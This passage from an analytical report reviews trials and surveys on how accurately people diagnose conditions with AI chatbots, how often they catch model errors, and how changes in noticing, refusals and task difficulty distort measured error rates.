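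Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users had scored below 20% in the trial. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they struggled with different scenarios than people did.

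The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. But one of the Oxford researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models' advice on how urgently to seek care suggest the same problems remain.

### Trials with a smaller loss or a benefit

A model can ask about symptoms that people don't know to mention. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SymptomAI* with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. The researchers, all at Google, randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of an assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

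Some participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and clinicians checked the assistant's lists of possible diagnoses for 517 of them. The versions that asked more questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The right diagnosis was among the first five possibilities 77.5% of the time when the assistant asked standard medical questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. If the 28% is a relative gain, the version that let the user lead was right about 59% of the time.

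Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the assistant, though they couldn't ask their own questions. The trial supports the Oxford explanation for the first part of the loss, since an assistant that collected more information did better. It didn't test the second part, because Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list, not what the user concluded from it, and had no group without AI.

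A smaller study had similar results with clinic patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) had an AI system called AMIE interview 100 people before urgent care appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the final diagnosis was among the first three in 75%. These patients then saw a doctor, so a misunderstanding would probably have done them less harm than someone deciding alone at home. The study had no comparison group.

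In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without it. On one case, 85.3% of the first group and none of the second gave the correct diagnosis. Medical students know which details of a case matter and can judge a suggested disease better than most patients, which would reduce both losses found in the Oxford trial. However, the result comes from only a few cases, and the gain might be much smaller on diseases the students already knew.

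People may also do about as well with a chatbot as with a search engine when learning about a subject rather than diagnosing a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had people research political issues with one or the other, and their knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount either way.

### How many errors people catch

The Oxford trial also gives a rough measure of how well people screen a model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right, and 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers were right. That is about 0.75 right and 1.46 wrong suggestions per conversation, and 0.51 right and 0.82 wrong conditions per final answer. If all the listed conditions came from the model, participants dropped 44% of its wrong suggestions and 31% of its right ones.

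A few participants were better at catching mistakes. Some steered the conversation away from an error, and one seems to have held back a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it. Others relied on the model's tone, including one who said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

People with some training may also miss a model's errors. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small randomised pilot in which teams of students made decisions about simulated injuries. Access to a model made them neither faster nor more accurate. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose a wrong answer, while the teams without one had mixed but generally better results. People working alone tend to make different mistakes, which a colleague may notice, but people who consult the same model can all make the same mistake, and their agreement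 is then poor evidence that they are right.

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, says people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of an error or believe the system's judgment is better than their own, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

### What surveys of users can detect

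Few people seem to check a chatbot's answers. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 19% of those 63 cross-checked what they read, and 48% followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines or health websites. Reeves (July 2026) reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

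Trust in AI is fairly high. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. They also cite US research in which only 24% of people who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what is true.

These habits limit what users can report. The rate of errors that people notice is the error rate multiplied by the chance of noticing one:

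noticed errors = error rate × share noticed

Suppose a model makes an error in 4% of replies and users notice a quarter of these errors, or 1% of replies. A new model makes errors in 3% of replies, but they are subtler, and users notice only a tenth of them. Noticed errors then fall by 70%, from 1% to 0.3% of replies, while real errors fall by only 25%. If users instead learned to check the new model's links and noticed half of its errors, noticed errors would rise to 1.5% of replies, even though the new model makes fewer errors.

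The wording of a survey question can also hide a change in the error rate. At ChatGPT's average of about 26 messages a week, a user gets 104 replies in four weeks. If errors were independent and people noticed all of them, 99% of users would meet at least one in that time at a 4% error rate, and 96% at a 3% rate. If a survey asked people whether they had met an error in the past month, the results would barely differ between these models. If people noticed errors in 1% and 0.3% of replies, the shares would be 65% and 27%, so a fall of 0.7 percentage points would look far larger than it was. Asking people to check the last ten replies they received would give a better estimate than asking them to remember.

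### When people ask for more

The number of people who encounter errors also depends on how many people use a model and what they use it for. The EBU and BBC put the share of people who get news from AI assistants at around 7% in 2025, and Advanced Television gives 10% for 2026. Both figures come from the Reuters Institute's annual surveys. If they are comparable and each person asks as many questions as before, the share of faulty answers would have to fall by 30% to keep the number of faulty answers constant.

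Chatbots also decline to answer less often than they did. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the EBU and BBC. This can increase the number of wrong answers even if accuracy improves. For example, a chatbot that declined 31 of 100 questions and got 10% of the rest wrong would give about seven wrong answers, while a successor that answered all 100 and got 8% wrong would give eight.

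Users may give better models harder work, as Epoch AI's staff did when they began to hand over basic charts once a model could make them. The broader evidence on whether tasks are getting harder is less clear. The growing share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work is a poor measure of difficulty, because a question about a hobby or an illness can be as hard as one about a job. The health trials show that requests on the same subject can also differ in difficulty, such as a request to explain a diagnosis and a request to make one.

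The invented example from the start of the report, in which a new model lowered the error rate from 4% to 3%, shows how much a shift in difficulty could matter. Suppose hard requests now double from 5% to 10% of use and simple ones fall to 75%. The improved model's error rate is then

0.75 × 1% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.95%

The error rate is back to nearly 4%, but the old model would have failed 5.95% of this harder mix of requests, so the new one still prevents two errors in every hundred. A user who only counts errors would see almost no progress. If developers reported error rates for both a fixed mix of requests and the current one, users could distinguish improvements in the model from changes in what they ask of it.
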